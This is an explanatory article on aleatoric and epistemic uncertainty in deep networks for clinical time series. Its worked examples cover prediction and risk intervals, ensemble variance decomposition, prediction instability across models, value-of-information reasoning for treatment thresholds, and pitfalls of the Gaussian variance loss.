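# Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in deep networks, and trustworthy bounds for clinical predictions

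## Data noise, model ignorance and the meaning of a prediction interval

Uncertainty quantification is the part of machine learning that estimates how wrong a prediction may be. A model that forecasts a patient's blood pressure can be wrong because the pressure fluctuates in ways that cannot be predicted from the patient's record. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, or data noise. The model can also be wrong because it has learned the wrong relation between the record and the pressure, which they call epistemic uncertainty, or model ignorance. Most current work concerns deep networks, which are stacks of simple computing layers. Training adjusts the layers' numerical settings, called weights, until the network's output fits past cases.

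### Clinical time series

A clinical time series is a set of timed measurements on one patient. In intensive care, a bedside monitor records the vital signs (heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate, temperature and oxygen saturation) every few seconds or minutes, though the chart may keep only an hourly value. Laboratory values such as lactate arrive a few times a day, and only when someone has ordered the test, so their timing partly reflects how worried the staff were. An electrocardiogram (ECG) samples the heart's electrical activity hundreds of times a second. Wearable devices can record for weeks, with gaps when the patient takes them off and interference when the patient moves.

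Reading such signals by hand is slow. De Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications*, reviewed 53 papers, most of them on electrical signals from the brain, heart, eyes and muscles. They estimate that a neurologist needs about two hours to score the sleep stages in one overnight brain recording. A model with usable uncertainty estimates could label most of the night and leave the doubtful stretches to the neurologist.

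Models of these series usually predict either a future value, such as systolic pressure (the peak pressure of each heartbeat) an hour from now, or the risk of an event, such as the probability that the patient develops sepsis by tomorrow. A forecast of a value can be nearly right, but a predicted risk can only be checked against whether the event happened, because nobody observes the risk itself.

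### From a single number to an interval

A *point estimate* is a single predicted value or risk, such as 120 mmHg in an hour or a 20% chance of sepsis. Standard classifiers give only a point estimate. De Jong and colleagues object that a single fitted model leaves out other predictions that are just as consistent with the training data, so its prediction can be confident and completely wrong.

A *predictive distribution* assigns a probability to every possible outcome. If the forecast is a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) centered on 120 mmHg with a standard deviation of 11.3, a clinician can calculate that the pressure has about a 4% chance of being below 100. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, treats predicting a distribution as the main difference between models with uncertainty and classical models. In a common design, the network outputs a mean and a variance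 instead of a single number.

A *prediction interval* is a range that should contain the patient's actual outcome with a stated probability. The middle 95% of the bell curve above, from 98 to 142 mmHg, is a 95% prediction interval. Valdenegro-Toro calls such a range a confidence interval, but statisticians usually use that term for a range around an unknown quantity such as an average. Anyone judging published bounds has to check which kind is reported, because a range for the average pressure of patients like this one can be far narrower than a range for this patient's next reading.

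A range of outcomes is of little use for an event such as sepsis, which either happens or doesn't, but a range for its probability can be useful. A *risk interval* is a range of plausible values for that probability, such as 12% to 28% around an estimate of 20%. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) uses an example from weather forecasting: a forecaster can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or can estimate it at 20% from so little data that the estimate is itself in doubt. Similarly, two patients may both have a predicted sepsis risk of 20%, even though the training records contain thousands of cases like the first patient's and almost none of the second patient's immune disorder. A risk interval is also harder to check than a range of outcomes, because the next day's chart will show whether the patient became septic but not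 what the risk had been.

*Coverage* is the share of cases in which the true outcome falls inside the stated interval. If a hospital issues 1,000 intervals at the 95% level and 950 of the later readings fall inside, coverage is 95%. Coverage would also be 95% if the intervals contained the reading for 98% of 900 stable patients but only 68% of 100 patients in shock, so the average can hide poor coverage in a subgroup. Hüllermeier and Waegeman call this average marginal coverage. Conditional coverage is much stronger, because it requires the stated share to hold at almost every value of the inputs, and so for patients in shock as well as for stable ones. As they remark, a patient wants to know how reliable a test is in her particular case. Coverage also has to be read together with width, since an interval from minus infinity to infinity always contains the outcome.

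*Calibration* is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Of 100 patients with a predicted sepsis risk of 20%, about 20 should develop sepsis. Similarly, when a model predicts intervals for future readings, its 50% intervals should contain about half the readings and its 80% intervals about four fifths. A calibrated model can still be useless at the bedside. For example, a model that gives every patient the ward's average sepsis rate is calibrated, but it can't show which patients are at higher risk.

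### Noise and ignorance

Aleatoric uncertainty is the variation in the outcome that would remain even if we knew the true relation between inputs and outcome. De Jong and colleagues write that even with unlimited training examples, the best possible function would not predict perfectly. For example, two patients with identical charts at noon can have blood pressures 15 mmHg apart at one o'clock because one woke up in pain.

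Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing that true relation. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure in both cases, but can look up the word in a dictionary, while the result of the toss can't be known beforehand. They also divide epistemic uncertainty into two kinds. Model uncertainty arises because the chosen type of model may be unable to represent the true relation, as when a straight line is fitted to a curve. Approximation uncertainty arises because, even if the type is adequate, training on too little data may produce a poor version of it.

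Similar faults in an ECG recording can cause different kinds of uncertainty. A disconnected lead, or a signal clipped at the limit of the recorder's range, destroys information, so de Jong and colleagues count the resulting uncertainty as aleatoric. Slow baseline drift and power-line hum only obscure the heartbeat, and a better model could learn to filter them out, so the reviewers count that uncertainty as epistemic. They also count as epistemic the errors that appear when a classifier is used on different people or hardware.

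What counts as noise depends on the inputs a model receives. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two groups of cases that overlap on one measurement but separate cleanly once a second is added. Similarly, predicting blood pressure from heart rate alone leaves a lot of scatter, some of which disappears when the model also receives the dose of a drug that raises pressure. That part of the scatter was irreducible only for a model without the dose. This is one reason Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modeling convention.

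The terms come from risk analysis. "Aleatory" goes back to the Latin *alea*, a dice game, and "epistemic" to the Greek *episteme*, knowledge, according to the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023). Earthquake hazard specialists used both terms with nearly today's definitions, which the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty* reproduces. In *Aleatory or epistemic?* (2009), Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen made the distinction depend on the modeler, calling uncertainty epistemic if the modeler sees a possibility of reducing it with more data or a refined model. Senge and colleagues applied the distinction to medical decisions in 2014. Kendall and Gal's *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017) did much to spread it through deep learning. Earlier Bayesian neural networks had captured one kind of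 uncertainty or the other, but Kendall and Gal captured both in a single network that labeled scenes and estimated distances in photographs, and they added the two variances.

### The law of total variance, worked for blood pressure

The same addition works for a deep ensemble, a group of networks that learn the same task separately from different random starting weights. For one patient, each member of the ensemble predicts a mean and a noise variance. By the law of total variance, the total variance equals the average of the members' noise variances plus the variance of their means:

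σ² = (1/M) Σ σᵢ² + (1/M) Σ (μᵢ − μ̄)²

Here M is the number of members, μᵢ and σᵢ² are the mean and noise variance of member i, and μ̄ is the average of the means. The formula comes from picking a member at random and drawing a pressure from its distribution. If the member is i, the expected squared distance of the pressure from μ̄ is σᵢ² + (μᵢ − μ̄)². The cross term drops out because the noise averages to zero around the member's mean. Averaging over the members gives the formula. Valdenegro-Toro reads the average noise variance as data uncertainty and the variance of the means as model uncertainty, since members that disagree cannot all match the true relation.

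Suppose five networks forecast systolic pressure for one patient:

| Network | Predicted mean (mmHg) | Noise standard deviation (mmHg) | Noise variance | Squared distance of mean from 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 | 9 | 81 | 64 |
| 2 | 118 | 10 | 100 | 4 |
| 3 | 120 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| 4 | 122 | 10 | 100 | 4 |
| 5 | 128 | 11 | 121 | 64 |
| Average | 120 | | 100.4 | 27.2 |

The noise part is 100.4 and the disagreement part is 27.2, so the total variance is 127.6 and the standard deviation is its square root, 11.3 mmHg. A Gaussian has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of its center, here 22.1 mmHg, so the interval runs from about 98 to 142 mmHg.

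The law holds for distributions of any shape, and only the last step assumes a Gaussian. The ensemble's forecast is a mixture of five Gaussians, so replacing it with a single Gaussian is an approximation. It makes almost no difference in this example, because the mixture also has 95% of its probability between 98 and 142. Some software divides the squared distances by M − 1 instead of M, which raises the disagreement part to 34 and widens the interval to about 97 to 143.

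Because variances add and standard deviations do not, the smaller part widens the interval less than one might expect. Noise alone would give an interval of 100 to 140 mmHg. Disagreement makes up a fifth of the total variance but widens the interval by only 2.5 mmHg at each end.

The imbalance is far greater when the prediction is about a yes-or-no event. Suppose five networks estimate a patient's risk of sepsis at 12, 18, 20, 22 and 28%. A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p), so the average risk of 20% gives a total variance of 0.16, of which disagreement between the networks accounts for 0.0027. Researchers more often make this split with entropy, another measure of spread. Almost all the uncertainty about whether this patient will become septic is noise, even though the highest of the five risks is more than twice the lowest. A clinician can therefore learn almost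 nothing from the total about how firm the 20% estimate is, and needs a risk interval to judge that.

### What would narrow the interval

More training data of the relevant kind should shrink the disagreement. Kendall and Gal trained a network to judge distances in photographs, using a quarter, half and then all of a set of 400 images. The epistemic variance fell from 7.73 to 4.38 to 2.78, while the aleatoric variance stayed near 0.5. When they tested the network trained on all 400 images on indoor scenes from another collection, its epistemic variance rose to 4.87, as it should on unfamiliar data. These results come from photographs rather than patient data, and the pattern was less clear in their other task, labeling street scenes. There the aleatoric estimate more than doubled when they tested on indoor images, although Kendall and Gal concluded that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase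 on unfamiliar data.

More records of the same kind do not reduce the noise. On their poster for the same work, Kendall and Gal name sensor precision as the remedy, and a hospital can also add informative inputs, such as the drug dose in the earlier example. For the patient in the table, removing all disagreement between the networks would narrow the interval from 98–142 to 100–140 mmHg, whereas halving every network's noise standard deviation, with the means unchanged, would narrow it to 106–134 mmHg. The National Academies point out that new information can also widen an interval by exposing a source of uncertainty that nobody had recognized.

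### The estimates behind the interval

This arithmetic doesn't check whether its inputs are correct. The noise standard deviations are estimates from the networks, which were trained without any correct values for the noise. If the patient's pressure really varies around 120 mmHg with a standard deviation of 15, the interval from 98 to 142 will contain it 86% of the time, not the stated 95%. The disagreement part is fragile too, because it is calculated from only five predictions. Without the network that predicted 128 mmHg, it would fall from 27.2 to 14.

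A more serious weakness is that disagreement between the networks reflects only the ways in which they differ. They usually share the same training records and design, and differ in their random starting weights. If the records contain no patients on a certain drug, or if the design cannot represent the drug's effect, all five networks may make the same mistake. Suppose the patient's future pressure actually has a mean of 105 mmHg and a standard deviation of 10. The interval from 98 to 142 would then contain it about 76% of the time. If the five networks had agreed perfectly on 120, the interval would have been narrower, 100 to 140, and would have contained the pressure only 68% of the time.

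## Deciding what a clinical bound must tell its user

Most clinical prediction models give a single risk estimate for each patient. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, argue that the models should also report how uncertain that estimate is. Building the same model many times and comparing the risk estimates for one patient can show this uncertainty.

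### Equal scores, different risks

Dusenberry, Tran and colleagues (2020) did this early on with intensive care data in *Analyzing The Role Of Model Uncertainty For Electronic Health Records*. They trained recurrent neural networks, which process a patient's record in time order, on MIMIC-III, a public database of 46,520 patients from one Boston hospital. The networks used inputs such as drugs, laboratory results and clinical notes, grouped by day, to predict whether the patient would die in hospital. After finding good settings for one network, the team trained 200 copies that differed only in the random seed, which fixes the starting weights and other random steps in training.

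The 200 networks had almost the same overall scores. Their AUC-ROC averaged 0.862 on the test patients, with a standard deviation of 0.003 across the networks. AUC-ROC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. The networks were also well calibrated, with an average gap of 1.6 percentage points between predicted and observed death rates. Yet for some patients, the highest and lowest of the 200 predicted risks differed by as much as 57.5 percentage points.

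Dusenberry and colleagues also compared the networks' decisions, setting each network's alarm threshold so that it would catch 70% of deaths. The decisions matched for one patient but were badly split for another. The choice of seed could also favor men or women, since networks that did better on one sex tended to do worse on the other (the correlation between the two scores was −0.44).

These results show that large disagreements happen, but not how common they are. Dusenberry and colleagues illustrate the split decisions with example patients and don't give the share of all patients whose decision would change. The 57.5-point gap is also an extreme, because it is between the two most distant of 200 networks. The evidence that the individual networks score alike comes only from the Boston hospital. For eICU, a second database of more than 200,000 admissions across the United States, the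 researchers report scores only for the networks' averaged predictions.

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, did count the conflicts, though in medical images. They trained 50 networks for each combination of five image collections and four network designs, changing only the random starting weights of the last layer. All but two of the 1,000 networks were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the best in their group. The share of images on which the 50 networks in a group did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound. "Indistinguishable" is a weak standard when there are few test images, and accuracy in one ultrasound group varied by up to 16 percentage points, but a hospital with the same test images couldn't have picked out the better networks either.

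The seed is also a fairly small source of disagreement. In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume (2026) compared its effect with that of drawing new training patients, using simulated data with known true risks. They trained on 500 patients and looked at test patients with a true risk between 40 and 50%. The middle 95% of a neural network's predictions spanned 13.7 percentage points when only the seed changed and 49.1 when they drew new training patients. Miller and Blume call the two effects comparable, but in this case the seed's effect is little more than a quarter of the other. Logistic regression, a simpler model that adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum to a probability, was about as accurate overall. Its predictions varied by 26 points with new training patients and did not change with the seed when the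 model was fitted by a method without random steps.

### Varying the modeling choices and the hospital

A developer also makes many choices before training begins. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) measured how much those choices matter. Their models estimated the probability that an ovarian tumor was malignant, which helps a doctor decide whether to refer the patient to a specialist cancer surgeon. The researchers tested every model on the same 100 patients from Leuven, Belgium. All used the same six predictors: age, tumor size, the proportion of solid tissue, the blood marker CA125, whether both ovaries had tumors, and whether the tumor had small outgrowths with blood flow.

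They tried 33 modeling methods, 27 of them versions of logistic regression and six built from decision trees. They combined each method with each of six ways of preparing the data, which differed in how they measured tumor size and handled missing CA125 values, and with training patients from each of three hospitals, in Leuven, Rome and Malmö. This gave 33 × 6 × 3 = 594 combinations. Training each combination on 100 random samples of patients produced 59,400 models, and they repeated this for three sizes of training sample. Each hospital had only about 1,000 patients, so the larger samples consisted of synthetic records that imitated the real ones.

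The table shows averages for the 100 test patients. A patient's 95% range is the width of the middle 95% of her estimated risks. The decision columns show the share of models that disagreed with the majority about whether a patient's risk reached 10%, a common threshold for ovarian tumors.

| Training patients | 95% range, new samples only | Minority decisions, new samples only | 95% range, all choices varied | Minority decisions, all choices varied |
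|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.22 | 6% | 0.46 | 12% |
| 2,000 | 0.10 | 2% | 0.41 | 11% |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 1% | 0.39 | 11% |

With 10,000 training patients, sampling alone changed a patient's predicted risk by only about 4 percentage points. When the methods, data preparation and hospitals also varied, the range averaged 39 points, and for one patient it covered almost the whole scale from 0 to 100%. The average AUC-ROC was 0.93 in both cases, so it did not reflect the difference. Training on 400 real patients gave the same average range, 46 points, as training on synthetic ones.

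The contrast between 0.04 and 0.39 makes the argument look somewhat stronger than it is. The 0.04 comes from the preferred method, a logistic regression. For the two main tree-based methods, sampling alone still gave ranges of 0.14 and 0.17 with 10,000 patients. The 59,400 models also varied in quality. Their AUC-ROC ran from 0.83 to 0.98, and some were worse for decisions than referring everyone or referring no one. Some recipes split continuous measurements in two at the median, although Barreñada and colleagues themselves list unnecessary splitting among discouraged practices. A careful developer would exclude such recipes and probably get a narrower range.

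However, they never varied the six predictors, which would probably have widened the range, and they tested no deep networks, so the 0.39 figure can't be applied to other models. The more general finding is that a 25-fold increase in training patients removed most of the sampling uncertainty but barely reduced the rest. A reader of a published risk interval should ask what its developers varied, because the usual statistical interval covers only sampling uncertainty.

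### Why no patient has one true risk

Some of the spread between hospitals may reflect real differences between their patients rather than error. About half of the tumors in the Rome data were malignant, compared with fewer than a quarter in Malmö. Patients with the same six measurements could therefore have a different chance of cancer in each city, and each city's model could be accurate for its own patients.

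A predicted risk is the rate of the event in a group of patients who share certain characteristics. Every patient belongs to many groups, such as women of 60, smokers of 60, or women of 60 with a lactate above 4, and their rates differ. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, traces it to the logician John Venn in 1866 and quotes the mathematician Richard von Mises, who called it "total nonsense" to name any value as an individual's risk.

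Stern gives an example with six patients, three of whom will have the event. Suppose a model divides them into a high-risk group with two events among three patients and a low-risk group with one among three. There are nine such divisions, since there are three ways to choose the two patients with events for the high-risk group and three ways to choose the one without. All nine are equally well calibrated and separate the patients equally well. But no patient has the same risk under all nine, because a patient who will have the event falls in the high-risk group in six of them and a patient who won't falls there in three.

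The same thing happens with real intensive care scores. Stern describes a study in which Lemeshow and colleagues applied two established mortality scores, APACHE II and MPM II, to 11,320 patients. The scores were similarly calibrated and similarly good at separating survivors from those who died. The risks they predicted differed by only one percentage point on average, but by more than 20 points for 19.8% of patients. The scores share only three inputs: coma, creatinine (a measure of kidney function) and blood oxygen level.

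Two such scores can give a patient different risks and both be correct, because each gives the death rate in a different group. But the 200 networks trained on MIMIC-III all received the same inputs and learned from the same patients, so they were estimating the same rate. If two of them gave different risks, at least one was wrong. Only the differences between the networks are clearly due to epistemic uncertainty.

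A risk interval is therefore meaningful only for a stated set of inputs and a stated population. Adding inputs makes the comparison group more like the patient but leaves fewer records from which to estimate the rate. With dozens of inputs, there may be no other patient exactly like this one, and the model has to rely on data from similar patients. *Prediction-Powered Conditional Inference* (Sui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) constructs a confidence interval for the average outcome at one exact set of inputs. This requires assuming that the average changes smoothly as the inputs change, and the paper tests the method on census incomes and blog posts rather than patients.

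### Does a treat-or-not decision need a bound?

This largely does not matter to a doctor who only has to decide whether to treat, because that decision depends on comparing the average risk with a treatment threshold.

Suppose doctors treat heart attack patients more aggressively when their risk of death within 30 days is above 2%. At exactly 2% they have no preference. Sadatsafavi, Lee and Gustafson (2021), in *Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling*, explain that such doctors must value treating one patient who would otherwise die as much as avoiding 49 unnecessary treatments, since 2% of patients need the treatment and 98% don't. In general, for a threshold z, one needed treatment is worth (1 − z)/z unnecessary ones. If one unit is the harm of an unnecessary treatment, the expected gain from treating a patient with risk p is

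gain = p × (1 − z)/z − (1 − p) = p/z − 1

The gain rises linearly with the risk, p. If a doctor has several candidate values for p, the average gain across them therefore equals the gain at their average, no matter how spread out they are.

With a threshold of 0.20, the gain from treating a patient with risk p is 5p − 1 units. Five networks all give patient A a risk of 0.30. They give patient B risks of 0.05, 0.05, 0.30, 0.55 and 0.55, which also average 0.30. The expected gain from treating is 0.5 units for each patient, so the doctor should treat both.

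Now suppose that a test could reveal which of the five values is right before the doctor decides. For A it would be worth nothing, because the values are all the same. For B it would sometimes change the decision:

| Risk for patient B | Gain if treated | Gain if the doctor knows this risk and chooses accordingly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.75 | 0 (no treatment) |
| 0.05 | −0.75 | 0 (no treatment) |
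| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 0.55 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Average: 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The test is worth 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 units for B, so the doctor should order it if its cost and harm total less than that. The average risk is enough to choose between treating and not treating now, but not to decide whether to gather more information first.

This calculation assumes that the five values are equally likely to be true, where "true" means the event rate among patients with the same inputs. Five networks that differ only in their seeds give little support for that assumption. They may share a mistake, in which case A's risk isn't known to be 0.30 and a test could be valuable for A too. The two low values for B may also be less likely than the others. If their combined probability were 20% instead of 40%, the test would be worth half as much. Any real test would also leave some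 doubt about the risk, so 0.3 units is the most the test could be worth under the calculation's assumptions.

The spread matters only when it crosses the threshold. If the doctor treated at 0.04, all five of B's values would call for treatment and the test would have no value. Miller and Blume found a similar pattern in GUSTO-I, a large trial of heart attack treatments. Their neural networks' predictions varied most for patients at high risk of death, but the threshold was only about 7%, so much of this variation did not change the decision.

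A different kind of test, one that showed whether the patient will have the event, would be worth 0.7 units for either A or B, because the doctor could spare the 70% of such patients who don't need treatment. A biopsy comes close to this when the question is whether a patient already has cancer, but no such test exists for a future event such as death within 30 days. Patient A's outcome is therefore very uncertain, but if the networks are right, a better model with the same inputs could not remove any of that uncertainty.

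Sadatsafavi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a whole population. They fitted a logistic regression to 1,000 GUSTO-I patients and used a treatment threshold of 2%. They measured benefit as needed treatments per patient, with a deduction for unnecessary ones. Using the model gained 0.0006 over treating everyone, while using the correct risks would have gained 0.0011, nearly twice as much. With a model fitted to all 40,830 patients in the trial, knowing the correct risks would have added almost no benefit. The correct risks are again rates for patients with the same inputs, so the comparison leaves out any benefit that new inputs could add.

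In standard decision theory, Sadatsafavi and colleagues write, the average benefit determines whether to adopt a model and the uncertainty determines whether to collect more data. This separation holds only if decision makers are indifferent to risk and lose nothing by reversing a decision. But hospitals can't recover the money they spend installing a model if they later remove it, and patients generally mind being harmed more than they value an equal benefit. Sadatsafavi and colleagues therefore think that uncertainty can also count against adopting a model. They advise caution in applying their method to machine learning models, because the many adjustable settings of these models may make the method's assumptions less safe.

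Uncertainty can also change the average risk. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would have a biopsy for prostate cancer if his risk were at least 5%. A fitted logistic regression puts his risk at 5.1%. When they refitted the model many times on resampled patients (bootstrapping), his average risk was 4.7%, which points to no biopsy. The two numbers differ because the model's formula is curved, so the risk at the average coefficients isn't the average risk. With a 5% threshold, the gain from a biopsy is 20p − 1, where p is his risk, so the gain is +0.02 units by the first estimate and −0.06 by the second. Such a small difference is a poor reason to demand bounds for every patient.

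### The case for reporting uncertainty anyway

Riley and colleagues recommend reporting the uncertainty of each risk even when doctors will act on the point estimate. Much of their argument concerns people other than the treating doctor, such as regulators and guideline committees, who must judge whether a model should be used at all. In one of their examples, a model developed on only 500 heart attack patients gave one person a 24% risk of death, with a 95% interval from about 8% to 58%. A comparable model developed on 40,830 patients gave much narrower intervals. Someone who saw only the point estimates could not tell which model's predictions were less certain.

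Intervals can also show that a model works poorly for a particular group. People with rare characteristics, or from groups underrepresented in the training data, tend to have less certain risk estimates. Riley and colleagues cite a model for cancer patients starting chemotherapy whose predictions were more uncertain for Black patients than for Asian or White patients, a difference that point estimates alone would not show.

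The width of a patient's interval can show whether the model is useful for that patient. CRASH, an online tool for traumatic brain injury, gives a hypothetical 54-year-old a 59% risk of death or severe disability at six months, with an interval from 47.7% to 69.3%. Every value in that range is a high risk. Riley and colleagues suggest that if the interval ran from 8.1% to 89.1%, it would be doubtful whether the model could inform the decision. A team could then rely on other evidence, or the model could withhold its prediction, as the later section on clinical use discusses.

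Some researchers don't think doctors should show every patient an interval. A doctor who says that 30 of 100 similar people will die within five years has already expressed uncertainty, and these researchers regard a further range around the 30 as a needless complication that may also increase anxiety. How a range affects a decision also depends on the patient. Suppose the estimated risk of prostate cancer is 0.5%, with an interval from 0.1% to 10%. An 85-year-old man with several other illnesses might reasonably decide against a biopsy, while a healthy man of 40 might worry about the 10% and ask for more tests.

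The patients they consulted generally wanted to know how uncertain a prediction was. A member of a group for people with Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, recalled a consultant's estimate of a 70% chance of survival and wondered how reliable it could have been. Knowing the range, the person thought, might have led to different treatment. These patients volunteered for the discussions, and their testimony can't show that intervals improve decisions. The case for giving intervals to model developers and regulators is stronger, because they have to judge the model as well as individual predictions.

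This proposal is also in tension with the ovarian cancer results. Bootstrapping repeats the developers' method on resampled patients, so it captures sampling uncertainty, which produced a range only 0.04 wide for the preferred model with 10,000 training patients. It doesn't capture the uncertainty from the choice of method or hospital. A narrow bootstrap interval shows that the developers had enough data for their method, but another team's reasonable model might still give the patient a very different risk.

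### A range for the outcome or for its probability

A doctor choosing an amount, such as a drug dose, usually needs a prediction interval. For example, a doctor lowering the dose of a drug that supports blood pressure needs to know how far the patient's pressure might fall.

In the earlier blood pressure example, five networks forecast an average of 120 mmHg, with a 95% prediction interval from 98 to 142. The disagreement between the networks alone would give a range of only about 110 to 130 for the mean pressure of such patients. A doctor who mistook this for the range of the next reading would think a pressure below 110 very unlikely, although it has a 19% chance according to the five forecasts together.

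Often only one end of the interval matters. If the danger is low blood pressure, a lower bound that the reading should exceed 95% of the time is more useful than a two-sided interval. In this example, that bound is about 101 mmHg. Similarly, a clinician choosing an insulin dose needs to know how low the patient's blood sugar might go.

For a yes-or-no event, the doctor needs a risk interval instead, and should compare it with the treatment threshold. The earlier sepsis patient had an average risk of 20% and an interval from 12% to 28%. If the threshold for giving antibiotics is 10%, the whole interval favors treatment. If it is 15%, the average still favors treatment, but the interval extends below the threshold, so a further test might be worthwhile.

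A forecast of a value can also give the risk of an event. Suppose the doctor wants an alarm if the patient's pressure is likely to drop below 100 mmHg. The five networks estimate the probability of such a drop at between 0.5% and 9%, averaging about 3%. The same five forecasts thus give the doctor a range of pressures for setting the dose and a range of probabilities for setting the alarm.

A hospital can check the coverage of its prediction intervals, and some methods guarantee it on average under certain conditions, as a later section explains. Nobody observes a patient's risk, so the hospital can't check risk intervals this way, but it can group patients by predicted risk and compare each group's predicted risk with its observed event rate. Riley and colleagues did this for the return of breast cancer within five years. Among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, the 95% interval for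 the actual rate ran from about 25% to 45%, so it didn't include the model's estimate. This interval is based on observed outcomes, but it is the same for everyone with a prediction of 20%, whatever their age or type of cancer.

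## Estimating noise in the data

In the blood pressure example, each of the five networks predicted a noise standard deviation as well as a mean. No chart records the correct standard deviation, so a network has to learn it from the size of its own errors.

The simplest estimate is a single standard deviation for all patients, calculated from the model's errors on past patients. It works badly when some patients are harder to predict than others. Suppose forecast errors have a standard deviation of 5 mmHg in the half of patients who are stable and 20 mmHg in the half who are in shock. The pooled standard deviation is 14.6 mmHg, so every 95% interval extends 28.6 mmHg on either side of the forecast. These intervals would contain almost every reading from the stable patients but only 85% of readings from those in shock. Statisticians call noise of constant size homoscedastic and noise that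 varies with the inputs heteroscedastic.

### The Gaussian loss

A network learns heteroscedastic noise through its second output, the variance σ², which in Valdenegro-Toro's design comes from the same shared layers as the mean μ. Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how badly the predictions fit past outcomes. The usual loss comes from the formula for a Gaussian, which gives an observed pressure y the probability density

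p(y) = 1/(σ√(2π)) × exp(−(y − μ)²/(2σ²))

Good predictions give the observed pressures a high density, and so a low negative logarithm of the density. Taking that logarithm and dropping the constant ½ log 2π gives

loss = log σ + (y − μ)²/(2σ²)

The first term penalizes a large σ and the second penalizes a σ that is too small for the error. For a forecast that is wrong by 10 mmHg:

| σ (mmHg) | log σ | Squared error / 2σ² | Loss |
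|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.61 | 2.00 | 3.61 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 0.50 | 2.80 |
| 20 | 3.00 | 0.12 | 3.12 |

The slope of the loss with respect to σ is 1/σ − (y − μ)²/σ³, which is zero when σ equals the size of the error. A network has to set σ before the error is known, so its average loss is lowest when σ² equals the average squared error among patients with similar inputs. Using a σ of 5 for the stable patients and 20 for those in shock gives an average loss of 2.80, compared with 3.18 for the pooled value of 14.6.

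The average squared error also includes any error in the predicted mean. If pressures vary around their true mean with a standard deviation of 8 mmHg, and the network's mean is 6 mmHg too high, the best σ is √(64 + 36) = 10 mmHg. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) note in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* that the predicted variance absorbs all the remaining error, so all of it counts as aleatoric.

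Because the Gaussian loss squares the errors, a few extreme readings can inflate σ. Valdenegro-Toro gives an alternative based on the Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails. Its loss is log s + |y − μ|/s, where s is the distribution's width. If σ and s are both 10 mmHg, an error of 50 mmHg adds 12.5 to the Gaussian loss but only 5 to the Laplace loss.

### When a large σ stops the mean from improving

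The slope of the Gaussian loss with respect to the mean is (μ − y)/σ², so a patient's error changes the mean less when σ is large. If the network fits some patients badly at first, it predicts a large σ for them, which slows the learning that would have improved the fit.

*On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer et al., 2022) demonstrated this with a nearly noiseless sine curve. A network trained on squared error fitted the curve well after 100,000 updates, but one trained with the Gaussian loss still fitted it poorly after 10 million. The second network first learned roughly a straight line and a σ to match its errors. It then began to fit the curve from one end, where σ shrank, until the points in the badly fitted region had about a hundredth of their normal influence.

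As a remedy, they multiply each case's loss by σ^(2β), with β between 0 and 1. The training software treats this multiplier as a fixed number, so the network can't lower the loss just by shrinking the multiplier. The slope for the mean becomes (μ − y)/σ^(2−2β). The table compares the size of this slope for a patient the network already predicts well and one it predicts badly.

| Loss | Error 2, σ 2 | Error 20, σ 20 |
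|---|---|---|
| Gaussian (β = 0) | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| β = 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| β = 1 (same as squared error) | 2 | 20 |

In a test of predicting how an object slides when pushed, the typical error was 0.0192 with the Gaussian loss and 0.0064 with β = 0.5. The Gaussian loss had in effect treated the most important cases, those in which objects interacted, as noise. The same could happen with sudden falls in blood pressure, since they are rare and hard to predict. *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026) derives the same suppression of the mean for data in which some outcome values are rare.

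Seitzer and colleagues suggest β = 0.5 as a starting point, and *Patch2Loc* (2025) uses it in a method for detecting brain lesions. However, when Seitzer and colleagues estimated distances in photographs, β = 0.5 slightly improved the mean but made the predicted distributions fit worse. On most of their 12 standard datasets, a loss based on Student's t-distribution, which also has heavy tails, gave better distributions, though usually with a less accurate mean. *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (2025) recommends a simpler precaution, which is to keep the predicted log variance within a reasonable range.

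Jordahn and colleagues generally did not see this failure when they trained networks on molecules, photographs of faces and tables of data. They trained until the mean stopped improving. They suspect that other researchers often stop when the Gaussian loss on held-out data is lowest, before the mean is accurate. Stopping early can't explain the failure on the sine curve, where training ran for 100 times as long as was needed with squared error, but it may explain many failures in practice.

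### When σ shrinks to almost nothing

Jordahn and colleagues found the opposite problem. A large network can memorize its training cases, including their noise. Its errors on those cases then approach zero, and so does σ. Suppose a network's errors have a standard deviation of 2 mmHg on training patients but 10 mmHg on new ones. If it has learned σ = 2, its 95% intervals extend only 3.9 mmHg on either side of its predictions and contain about 30% of the new patients' readings.

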